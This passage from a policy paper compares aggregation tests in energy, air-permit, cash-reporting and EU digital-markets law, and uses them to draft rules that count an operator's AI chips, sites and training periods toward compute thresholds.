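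Energy law has a site test that leaves less to judgement. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 gives small renewable power plants favourable terms for selling electricity to utilities, but only up to 80 megawatts at one site. For decades, plants with the same owner counted as being at separate sites if they were more than a mile apart. Utilities complained that developers were dividing large wind farms into blocks of up to 80 megawatts and placing them just over a mile apart.

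The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) replaced that rule in Order 872 in 2020. Plants that use the same energy source and belong to the same owner or its affiliates count as one site if they are a mile or less apart, and as separate sites if they are ten miles or more apart. Nobody can challenge either conclusion. Between those distances, FERC presumes the sites are separate, but an opponent can rebut this with evidence such as a shared grid connection, common financing or construction by the same company within 12 months.

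FERC measures distance from the plant whose status is in question, so neighbouring plants can get different results. Suppose a developer has three 30-megawatt solar farms in a row, each 0.8 miles from the next. The middle farm has two neighbours within a mile, so its total is 90 megawatts and it does not qualify. Each outer farm has only one, so its total is 60 megawatts and it qualifies unless an opponent proves that the other outer farm, 1.6 miles away, is at the same site. A transitive rule, which follows the chain from neighbour to neighbour, would treat all three as one 90-megawatt site.

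| Rule, for sites under common ownership or control | Sites count together | The facts decide | Sites count separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, oil and gas (2016) | Within a quarter of a mile, with shared equipment | No middle zone | All other separate sites |
| EPA, other industries (2019) | Touching properties | Nearby properties, with no fixed distance | Properties that are not nearby |
| Virginia, data centres (2025) | Under an eighth of a mile | Between an eighth and a quarter | A quarter of a mile or more |
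| FERC Order 872 (2020) | One mile or less | Between one and ten miles, presumed separate | Ten miles or more |

### Data centres and their power plants

EPA has not written a special source test for data centres. Its online guide for developers, updated on 1 October 2026, directs them to the Meadowbrook letter and the 2019 memorandum. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, by the law firm Jackson Walker, explains that treating a data centre and the power plant beside it as one source can push their combined emissions over the major-source threshold. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* says the guide explains, among other things, how to ensure that nearby sites under common control are not counted together.

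A lawsuit over data centers in San Antonio, Texas, raises the question of which sites should be added together. Vantage Data Centers has two campuses there, and another company, VoltaGrid, owns the gas plants that supply them. In 2024 and 2025 the companies obtained four minor-source permits covering 423 megawatts of gas plants and 151 diesel generators. Three environmental groups sued on 21 September 2026, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). In their earlier notice, the groups alleged that the two campuses together could emit about 5,600 tons of nitrogen oxides and more than 70 tons of formaldehyde a year. Vantage responded that it was committed to complying with the law and had worked closely with regulators, according to Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over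 West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026).

WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) calls it a novel question whether a data centre and its dedicated power plant are one source. Location and industrial group seem to favour the plaintiffs, since the gas plants are on the campuses and exist to supply them. Control is harder to show. If the court follows EPA's 2018 letter, the plaintiffs would need evidence, probably from the contracts, that one company can dictate how the other runs its engines or whether it adds more. Showing that Vantage and VoltaGrid depend on each other would not be enough.

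The plaintiffs may not need to show that the two companies count as one source if the gas plants exceed the threshold by themselves. That would depend on how the court calculates potential to emit, which is already in dispute in Texas. The University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* describes an April 2025 letter in which two of the same groups accused the state regulator of approving quick permits for gas plants that were really major sources. *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the developers argued in November 2026 that the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision is unconstitutional. If the court agrees, it may never reach either issue.

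### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-known dispute concerns xAI, which SpaceX now owns, and is mainly about whether certain equipment counts at all. xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines without permits at Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2025, local regulators approved a permit for 15 turbines (Wittenberg, 2025, *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*), and xAI removed the other 20.

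For Colossus 2, xAI put its turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data centre and across the state line (IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). Mississippi's regulator decided that the turbines needed no air permit for up to 12 months because they were on trailers and therefore "temporary" and "mobile". It later gave some of them another five months (Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026)). By October 2026, the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI concerned 69 turbines. The regulator has separately permitted 41 permanent turbines in the name of xAI's affiliate MZX Tech (Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026)).

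The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the trailer-mounted turbines in April 2026. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The complaint estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or roughly 63 tons each. If that estimate is right, a regulator who assessed each turbine separately would find none above 100 tons a year, but any two together would exceed that amount.

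The turbines exceed the threshold without the data centre, so the case does not depend on joining the two sites. Their layout still shows how much the meaning of "adjacent" matters. The plant supplies the data centre, and the two are about as far apart as the two General Motors operations. They might have been one source under EPA's 1981 reasoning, but they probably are not under the 2019 memorandum and clearly would not be by Virginia's distances.

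Regulators also disagree about temporary equipment. In January 2026, EPA restated its longstanding policy that such turbines need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. The law firm Clark Hill explains that EPA's new emission standards for turbines include a category for temporary units used for less than 24 months. Operators may not keep replacing one temporary unit with another to avoid permitting, the firm adds. Mississippi's air-quality chief told the Memphis Flyer that he had found nothing in the rule requiring a permit. By May, EPA was considering classifying some portable units as mobile sources after all, according to Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026).

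An exemption for temporary or portable computing equipment would lead to the same dispute, since operators can install chips in shipping containers or rent them for a few months. The exemption would have to bar operators from replacing one temporary unit with another, and temporary units would still have to count toward the operator's total.

### What carries over to AI clusters

Distance is a reasonable test for pollution, because much of the harm falls on people nearby, but a poor one for chips. Microsoft has linked data centres about 700 miles apart for training, and every rule in the table would count them separately. EPA did not want to count distant sites along a pipeline together, but a compute rule may need to do so for distant sites along a fibre route.

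A compute rule could save an authority some work by treating all the chips that one group owns within a mile as a single cluster without further proof, as FERC does for power plants. It should not copy FERC's outer limit, which guarantees that sites ten miles apart count as separate, because operators could then avoid aggregation by building that far apart. Beyond the first mile, the rule would need to require a functional link between sites, such as the one in the November 2026 export rule.

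EPA spent decades weighing how businesses depend on each other, and this produced inconsistent decisions. That is a reason for caution about tests based on functional links, but a network connection is narrower and easier to measure than "interrelatedness" in general.

Rebuttable presumptions would also work well in compute rules, but FERC's may put the burden of proof on the wrong side for clusters. FERC presumes that sites between one and ten miles apart are separate, so an opponent has to produce evidence that they are not. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a power plant's grid connection and land, but much less about a private network between data centres, whose records the operator holds. It would make more sense to presume that one corporate group's sites work together and let the operator show that they do not. The drawback is that an honest company with unconnected sites would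 have to prove that no connection exists.

The treatment of potential emissions suggests a way to reduce that drawback. The rule would count every chip at its rated capacity, and an operator could lower its total by accepting an enforceable limit, for example on the speed of the link between two sites. An unenforceable promise not to train across the sites would not lower the total, just as a promise not to run the generators does not lower a site's potential emissions.

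The limit would also have to hold continuously. Limits on generators often allow a set number of operating hours per year, but 120,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. An operator allowed to connect its sites for 7% of the year would have time for a frontier-scale training run.

The test of control in the Meadowbrook letter is useful for thinking about rented chips. EPA asks who can dictate the decisions that the air rules are about, and that may not be the company's owner. For a rule on training, the relevant decision is what the chips run. A developer that rents from several providers may make that decision for all the rented chips without controlling any of the providers.

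## What period is added together, and whether intent matters: lessons from cash reporting

A rule that adds up separate acts has to set the period over which it counts them. EU merger law looks back two years, and US air-permit policy presumes that changes to a plant three or more years apart are unrelated. US cash-reporting law adds up transactions within a single business day, whatever the customer intended. Customers could avoid a report by spreading their cash over several days, so Congress made it a crime to split transactions with that intent.

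### The $10,000 threshold

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. The report identifies the person who carried out the transaction and anyone they were acting for. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, keeps the reports for investigators to use. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

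The cash reporting threshold did not change in 2025 or 2026, despite pressure to raise it. In January 2026, Representative Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* proposed raising it to $30,000 and updating it every five years. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that lawmakers pressed FinCEN's director for an increase in July. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department was working on higher thresholds that would consider how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. FinCEN's proposal of 17 November concerns how banks identify the owners of business customers, and National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* describes no change to the cash threshold.

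FinCEN has set a lower threshold for certain money services businesses in some places near the Mexican border. Its March 2025 order set the amount at $200, and FinCEN raised it to $1,000 that September (Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025)). The current order covers parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico and expires on 1 March 2027 (Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026)). Orders like these let an authority lower a threshold in one area for about six months at a time, without putting the same burden on the rest of the country.

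### Adding up one day's cash

Without an aggregation rule, a customer with $12,000 could avoid a report by splitting it between two branches. The Treasury's rule (eCFR, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*) prevents this by treating all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day.

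Cash paid in and cash taken out have separate totals, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 has not passed the threshold. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 on Saturday and another $6,000 on Monday therefore has a total of $12,000 for Monday.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) is a ruling about two banks with the same parent company, one of which accepted cash deposits on behalf of the other. The bank that held the account had to count deposits made at its sister bank only if it knew about them. Under the ruling, a bank knows about transactions if a partner, director, officer or employee does, or if one of its existing computer or manual systems allows it to add them together. Sharing a parent company therefore does not by itself give two banks knowledge of each other's customers.

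### The structuring offence

The ban on structuring applies to customers, who have no duty to file the report. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bars anyone from causing a bank to fail to file a report, or structuring a transaction, for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement. The regulatory definition of structuring, quoted in *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, covers transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days". It has no time limit and extends to deposits at unrelated banks.

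Structuring carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to ten if the person was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Structuring is a crime even if the money does not come from crime. A separate money-laundering statute covers people who structure the proceeds of certain crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026).

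Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at each of two branches of the same bank on the same day. If the bank knows that both deposits are hers, it must report $12,000, even if she used the second branch only because it was near her office. If she used two branches to avoid a report, she has committed an offence, even if the bank connected the deposits and filed the report.

Now suppose she deposits $6,000 on Tuesday and $6,000 on Wednesday. The bank does not have to file a currency transaction report, because neither day's total exceeds $10,000. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) confirms that banks do not add up deposits from different business days for this report, but that such deposits can still be structuring. The bank sees the same two deposits whether or not she is structuring. She has done nothing wrong if she deposited the cash as her shop took it in,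 but she has committed a crime if she had all $12,000 on Tuesday and kept half of it back to avoid the report.

Banks deal with this uncertainty through a second kind of report, the suspicious-activity report. A bank must file one on transactions that total at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. The deposits on Tuesday and Wednesday together pass that amount. But FFIEC advises banks not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. The bank should first look at the account's history and what it knows about the customer.

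Banks' monitoring duty grew over time. According to a since-rescinded bulletin from OTS, a former regulator of savings banks, the Treasury indicated when it first defined structuring that banks needed no separate systems to detect cash totals spread over several days. By 2005, FinCEN expected every bank to have systems for identifying suspicious patterns, though each bank could adapt them to its size, services and customers.

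### What the customer has to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. When he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, an official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino provided transport to nearby banks. Ratzlaf knew that banks also had to report, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks. According to the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), each cheque was for $9,500 and he used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt, which implies that he bought eight.

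Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting it was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. The penalties at the time applied to people "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "willfully" must require more than intending to evade the reports, because the offence already included that intent.

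Ginsburg also rejected the government's argument that structuring is so obviously wrong that anyone who does it must have a bad purpose. A shop owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to make a tax audit less likely. Other people might split deposits because they fear a report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She added that US law often allows people to split a transaction. In 1873 the Court accepted that someone could avoid a two-cent stamp duty on cheques for $20 or more by writing two $10 cheques. Taxpayers could also give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without having to report a taxable gift.

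Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the dissenters, answered that someone who knows about the reports and deliberately prevents one is hardly acting innocently, and already has notice that the law regulates cash. He expected the decision to make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer what a defendant knew from his behavior.

Blackmun's concern was at least partly justified. Investigators had generally not collected evidence of whether suspects knew structuring was illegal, and prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. People already convicted also began to challenge their convictions. Congress removed the willfulness requirement effective 23 September 1994, about eight months after the decision. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade a report, so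 the shop owner in Ginsburg's example would be guilty.

A compute rule could avoid the dispute over knowledge of the law more easily than a cash reporting rule. Companies that can afford tens of thousands of AI chips usually have lawyers, and a provider could state in its contracts that splitting compute to avoid a report is illegal. In 1988 the Treasury considered making banks give customers such a notice, but it withdrew the proposal the following year.

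Proving a company's purpose would be harder, because it may have several. Suppose a developer builds three data centres because no single site has enough power, and its planning documents also note that each falls below the reporting threshold. Avoiding the report was an advantage of the plan, but perhaps not the reason for it. The phrase "for the purpose of evading" leaves unclear whether evasion must be the main purpose or one of several. A legislator who copies the phrase should settle this in the text, since almost every large developer will know the threshold.

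### Companies with the same owner

Merger law generally adds together everything under one ultimate parent. Cash reporting starts from the opposite presumption. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) says banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons, and should not add their cash together merely because they have the same owner.

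A bank can rebut the presumption that businesses are independent with information it obtains in the ordinary course of business. Signs that they are not independent include sharing employees and an address, repeatedly using one company's account to pay another's expenses, and using business accounts to pay the owner's personal bills. FinCEN sets no fixed number of signs, so each bank has to judge from all the facts. Once a bank concludes that businesses operate as one, it must add their transactions together from then on.

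In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. On the same day, an employee of one company deposits $6,000 in its account and an employee of the other deposits $5,000 in that company's account. If the bank has already found that the companies are not independent, it should report the combined $11,000. It would not have had to report either deposit if the companies had been separate in practice.

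The presumption does not apply when the same individual makes both deposits. If an employee puts $5,000 into his own account and later that day deposits $6,000 for his employer, a bank that knows of both must file a report, even if he and the company are otherwise independent. The rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" one person, so deposits are added together if the same person makes them or if they are made for the same person.

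Banks often know who owns the businesses they serve. Under FinCEN's customer due diligence rule, they must identify each person who owns 25% or more of a company, subject to some exemptions, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. So besides allowing for missing information, the presumption of independence reduces the number of reports on families or investors who own several unrelated businesses.

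For AI clusters, this presumption would make splitting too easy. A parent company could divide its chips among subsidiaries and keep their staff and accounts separate until it wanted to use all the chips for one job. Cash from two businesses can also serve a common purpose, but a parent that connects its subsidiaries' chips can train a larger model than any of them could train alone. The control tests in merger law are a safer starting point for companies in one group.

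FinCEN's signs would be more useful where customers have no formal ownership link. If three apparently unrelated customers share administrators, pay each other's compute bills and store copies of the same model, a provider has good reason to treat them as one customer. The provider could find much of this in its account and billing records, without investigating the customers' shareholders.

### Seizures from people with legal money

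The structuring offence let the government take money without proving any other crime. Civil forfeiture, a court procedure against property, had never required proof of willfulness, even when criminal conviction did. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could therefore seize a bank account because of its pattern of deposits, whatever the source of the cash.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax matters (TIGTA) reviewed a sample of seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in a critical report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). In 83% of the investigations, the money had a legal source and the auditors found no tax violation (ABA Banking Journal, 2017). These 231 cases led to the forfeiture of $17.3 million. Another 7.5% involved money from a legal source but with tax violations, and 9.4% involved illegal activity or money from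 an illegal source.

The IRS obtained $130.6 million through civil forfeiture in 649 investigations over the same period. ABA Banking Journal inferred from the sample that a "massive sum" must have come from businesses that had broken no other law. That sum is hard to estimate because the cases involving legal money were smaller, averaging about $75,000, compared with about $201,000 across all 649. If the sample was representative, the 83% of investigations involving legal money would account for about $40 million, or 31% of the total.

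The IRS replied that it had broken no law, because the Bank Secrecy Act does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In October 2014, it had already adopted a policy of not seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior executive approved, as its commissioner told lawmakers in testimony quoted by JD Supra. Members of both parties reintroduced a bill to limit such forfeitures in April 2017, days after the inspector general's report (Money Laundering News, 2017). The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 allows the IRS to seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the person structured the money to conceal another crime.

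The review shows how enforcement can concentrate on the cases that are easiest to prove. An authority can establish a pattern of deposits from bank records alone, but has to investigate to find out where the money came from. The review does not show that structuring laws fail to catch criminals, since it examined seizures and could not measure the crimes that the laws prevented. The similar risk with a compute rule is that an authority would penalise harmless companies whose rentals resemble splitting, while the developers it was worried about hid their splitting better. One safeguard would be to require a late report and a modest fine when a company has miscounted or misunderstood the rule, and reserve severe penalties for deliberate concealment.

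The reports are also burdensome. The number of currency transaction reports has grown, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed, because it pushes more ordinary transactions over the fixed $10,000 threshold each year. Some members of Congress and financial companies question whether the reports are useful enough to justify the work, though a 2020 GAO review found that many law enforcement agencies considered them an important source of information. Fixed compute thresholds also cover more ordinary activity over time, and Loudermilk's automatic update every five years would probably be too slow for them.

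### How long a period would suit compute

A one-day period suits cash because a deposit happens at a single moment and the bank records it at once. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so a rule that had providers add up each customer's compute over a single day would cover only enormous customers. The table shows how many H100s would have to run continuously at 40% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations within each period.

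| Period added together | H100s needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 day | About 2,900,000 |
| 30 days | About 98,000 |
| 90 days | About 33,000 |
| 180 days | About 16,000 |
| 1 year | About 8,000 |

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 60 days at a time, and moves its partly trained model at each switch. It performs about 4.1 × 10^25 operations during each rental and about 1.2 × 10^26 in total. A rule that adds up operations over 180 days would catch the training run, but a 90-day rule would miss it even if an authority had all three providers' records, because no 90-day period contains more than about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

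The period also has to be rolling, counted back from any date, to avoid the year-end gap in the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance. With fixed half-years, the developer could start on 1 April and do about half the operations before 1 July and the rest after.

A longer period would cover more customers who do not intend to train a frontier model. A company that uses 8,000 H100s all year to answer users' questions would reach 10^26 operations without training anything. A rule that counts only the compute used for one model, as the EU's AI Act does, avoids this problem and needs no period. However, a compute provider often does not know which model a customer is working on.

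The rules on carrying cash across the US border offer a compromise. Anyone who takes more than $10,000 into or out of the country "at one time" must report it. Code of Federal Regulations (2011) ordinarily defines that phrase as one calendar day, but extends it to "one or more days" if the person's purpose is to evade the report. A compute rule could similarly use a short period for everyone and a longer one for deliberate splitting. Most companies would then have a simple calculation. An authority would have to prove purpose only when the short period was not enough, though those cases also have the most at stake.

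### What a provider can see

Banks and compute providers each see only their own transactions with a customer. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at each of two unrelated banks on the same day, neither bank has to file a currency transaction report. The structuring offence covers both deposits, but someone has to discover them. Similarly, if a developer rents 40,000 H100s from each of three providers, the total exceeds a 101,000-chip threshold, but no single provider's share does. This limited view matters more for compute, because each provider's share can be very large and still look like an ordinary order.

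An intermediary sometimes knows more about a customer's transactions than any one party handling them. In one ruling, FinCEN considered a customer who sent money through two agents of the same licensed company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both. Since the duty to add up cash depends on what the institution knows, the company's knowledge should be enough to require a report. A reseller that finds chips for a customer at several data centres could likewise add up orders that each data centre sees only in part.

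FinCEN's definition of knowledge, which includes what a bank's existing systems can calculate, would also work for a single provider. Cloud companies measure each customer's use to bill for it, so they could hardly claim not to know the total. But the definition gives them no reason to look beyond their own records, whereas the presumption of knowledge in the November 2026 export rule gives chip suppliers a reason to do so.

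A compute rule could put a reporting duty on developers as well as providers. The Treasury had the power to require reports from bank customers too, but chose to put the duty on the banks. Banks have millions of customers, but few developers can rent 100,000 chips, so requiring each developer to report its total compute from all providers would be manageable. Each developer knows its own total, and an authority could use the providers' records to check that the report is complete.

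Suspicious-activity reports are the closest model for that check. They start below the main threshold, allow a bank to consider several days together, and go to one bureau that can compare information from different banks. The cash rules set the lower limit at half the main threshold, but the limit for compute would need to be well below that. Half of 101,000 chips is about 50,000, and the developer with 40,000 at each of three providers would still be below it. If the limit were a tenth, or about 10,000 chips, a developer would need at least 11 providers to exceed the main threshold while staying below the lower limit at each.

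The duty to report suspicion would be of limited use if providers did not know what to look for. A rental just below the threshold is weak evidence of splitting, like the $9,900 deposits in the bank examiners' manual. Steady, heavy traffic between a customer's rented chips and another provider's data centre would be better evidence that both are being used to train the same model, though low-communication training produces much less traffic. Automatic reports on every customer above the lower limit would not depend on the provider's judgement, but would include many customers who are doing nothing wrong.

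Low reporting limits can produce a very large number of reports, as they have in banking. Structuring is one of the most common suspected crimes in suspicious-activity reports, according to FFIEC. National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* says FinCEN is now trying to reduce low-value reporting. There should be far fewer reports on compute customers, because renting 10,000 H100s is much rarer than depositing $5,000. An authority could realistically read every report and ask the developer about its other rentals.

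## Writing an aggregation rule for attested clusters

Export, merger, emissions and cash-reporting law offer about twenty tests for deciding what to add together. A few suit AI clusters as they are, but the rest need changes or do not transfer. The table shows how well each test suits an attested cluster, meaning one whose number and type of chips an authority can check against signed evidence from the hardware.

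The last three tests come from the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online platforms are important routes between businesses and consumers. Its thresholds depend partly on how many people use a service, so a company could try to stay below them by presenting one service as two.

| Borrowed test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single data centre (Executive Order 14110) | Does not transfer | Distant sites can train one model |
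| Minimum link speed (2024 Commerce proposal) | Transfers with changes | It should measure the whole connection, not each channel |
| "Linked data centers" (2026 export rule) | Transfers with changes | It is unclear whether the sites must actually work together |
| Aggregate TPP (2026 export rule) | Transfers | It avoids disputes over number length |
| More than 50% of a facility (2023 export control) | Does not transfer | Adding unrelated chips lowers the share |
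| Yearly allowance (AI Diffusion Rule) | Does not transfer | The total resets every January |
| Ultimate parent and 50% control (US merger law) | Transfers with changes | It misses rented chips |
| Decisive influence (EU merger law) | Does not transfer | Operators would have to reassess it whenever they added chips |
| Purchases within two years (EU merger law) | Transfers with changes | It covers only deals between the same parties |
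| Substance over form (US merger law) | Transfers | It covers shell companies that own chips in name only |
| Potential to emit (US air permits) | Transfers | Rated capacity is easy to check, and an enforceable limit can lower it |
| Adjacent properties (US air permits) | Transfers with changes | Nearby sites probably work together, but distant ones may too |
| Same industrial group (US air permits) | Does not transfer | Businesses in different industries can share a training job |
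| Power to dictate relevant decisions (US air permits) | Transfers with changes | For AI, the relevant decision is what the chips run |
| Substantially related projects (US air permits) | Does not transfer | A capacity total already includes chips installed earlier |
| Rebuttable distance presumption (US energy law) | Transfers with changes | The operator holds the evidence, so the operator should produce it |
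| One business day (cash reporting) | Does not transfer | Training takes weeks or months |
| Independence of businesses with one owner (cash reporting) | Does not transfer | A parent can connect its subsidiaries' chips |
| Knowledge from existing records (cash reporting) | Transfers | Providers already measure use for billing |
| Structuring offence (cash reporting) | Transfers with changes | It can punish people who had nothing else to hide |
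| Ban on splitting services (DMA) | Transfers with changes | It requires proof of purpose |
| Geography does not make services distinct (DMA) | Transfers | It requires no proof of purpose |
| Leaving out unusual months (DMA) | Does not transfer | A frontier-scale training run can fit in one month |

### What the draft rule counts

The rule below is an original proposal, not existing law. It has five clauses and uses a threshold of 1.6 billion TPP, which is the old threshold of 10^20 operations per second multiplied by a number length of 16 bits. That is about 101,000 H100s, or about 29,600 of Nvidia's newer B300s. A legislature could choose a different threshold and keep the wording.

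Every chip counts at its rated performance, whether it is busy or idle. The first clause aggregates the chips that one corporate group owns or uses, and the second specifies which of them form a single cluster. A group with 40,000 H100s at each of three unconnected sites therefore has 120,000 chips in total but no cluster above the threshold.

### Clause 1: whose compute

> A person's compute is the total TPP of all AI chips, in any country, that its ultimate parent or any entity the parent controls owns, has reserved, has a right to use, or is using. Control means holding at least half of the votes or profits, or the power to appoint at least half of the directors. For duties about what chips run, chips that a provider has rented to an unrelated customer count toward the customer's compute, not the provider's.

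The control test covers chips divided among subsidiaries, and the use test covers chips that a developer rents from several providers, even if it owns none.

The use test also makes the 50% line matter less. If two companies each own 60,000 H100s and 49% of a joint venture with another 60,000, neither controls the venture under US merger law. But if both have a right to use its chips, the draft counts 120,000 for each. They could avoid the higher count only by giving up access to the venture's cluster, which would actually reduce their compute.

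The draft counts chips that a customer "has reserved, has a right to use, or is using", which is narrower than counting all the chips it "could use". Anyone with an account at a large cloud company could in principle rent thousands of idle chips tomorrow, so a rule that counted those chips would put every customer over the threshold. The draft therefore counts on-demand chips only while the customer is using them.

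The last sentence of the clause lets the same chips count toward a cloud company's total for the duty to report where they are, and toward its customer's total for the duty to test or secure a model.

Counting chips regardless of which country they are in matters because customers can use them remotely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that data centres and providers could therefore move to less regulated places. An authority cannot easily inspect a data centre abroad, but it can require a company under its jurisdiction to report the chips it uses there.

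The draft also drops US merger law's exclusion of foreign states, so a government can be an ultimate parent. This could put a ministry and a state university in the same group, but under the second clause their sites form one cluster only if they are close together, connected or training the same model.

### Clause 2: which sites

> Sites in one person's compute are one cluster if they are within a mile of each other. The authority shall presume that more distant sites are one cluster if they have contributed to the same training job, or if private links between them can carry at least 100 Gbit/s in total. Generating data for a model's training is part of the training job. The operator must declare its private links. The operator can rebut the presumption by showing that the sites have shared no training job in the past 180 days and that an enforceable limit prevents them from sharing one.

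A private link is one that the operator owns, leases or has reserved, which excludes the ordinary internet connection that every site has. The 100 Gbit/s figure comes from Executive Order 14110, but the draft applies it to the whole connection between two sites, so dividing a cable into slower channels makes no difference.

A rough calculation shows why the figure should not be much higher. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, is 16 trillion bits, which take 160 seconds to send over a 100 Gbit/s link. With a low-communication method that exchanges results once every 500 steps of five seconds each, the sites exchange results only every 2,500 seconds. The exchange would therefore take about 6% of the time even if all the chips waited for it. At 5 Gbit/s, the fastest link in Google's experiment across four regions, the same exchange would take 3,200 seconds, longer than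 the interval between exchanges.

Developers can compress the data or exchange it less often, so no link speed separates sites that can train together from sites that cannot. This would be a serious flaw in a definition, but it matters less in a presumption, which only settles who must produce the evidence. The operator has to show that its sites work separately if the link is faster than 100 Gbit/s; otherwise, the authority has to show that they shared a training job.

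The sentence on generating data covers sites that only produce task attempts for reinforcement learning. The European Commission's guidelines similarly count the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The DMA has a comparable rule for deciding whether a company offers one service or several. Under its annex, a company may not treat two services of the same type as distinct mainly because they have different domain names or serve different places. It must treat them as distinct if people use them for different purposes. Companies argue over this, and Caratozzolo's *The Digital Markets Act in action* has a section on claims that one service consists of several.

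The part on geography suits clusters well, since an operator should not be able to count one cluster as two just because its parts are in different places. The part on purpose suits them less well, because a site that answers users' questions today can join a training run tomorrow, whereas a social network and a map service will probably still have different purposes next year. The draft therefore requires both a limit that prevents joint training and records showing that none has taken place. The limit could be a cap on the link's speed or a setting in the scheduling software, as long as inspectors can check it.

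Rebuttals also take time. According to the Council of the EU, Apple told the Commission on 27 November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had reached the DMA's thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission then had 45 working days to decide whether the argument was substantial enough to investigate. Under Article 17(3), it aims to finish such an investigation within five months.

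A similar timetable would be too slow for AI training if the operator were exempt in the meantime. In 45 working days, or about nine weeks, 120,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations. The authority should therefore count the sites together until it accepts the operator's evidence.

### Clause 3: what period

> A cluster's size on any date is the largest it has had in the preceding 180 days. A training job also meets the threshold if it has used more than 48 billion TPP-days across all sites since it began. Training the same model again within 180 days counts as part of the same job.

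The first sentence of the draft counts the largest cluster the operator had on any one day of the period, so the operator can't avoid the threshold by dispersing its chips shortly before a reporting date. Adding up every chip it had during the period would be simpler, but a company that replaced 60,000 H100s with 60,000 others would then appear to have 120,000.

The DMA gives less weight to short peaks. It uses the average number of monthly users over most of the financial year, and companies may leave out a month with an unforeseen surge. A one-month surge in users is weak evidence of a platform's lasting importance. But an operator that connects 120,000 H100s for one month can complete a run of 10^26 operations in that time.

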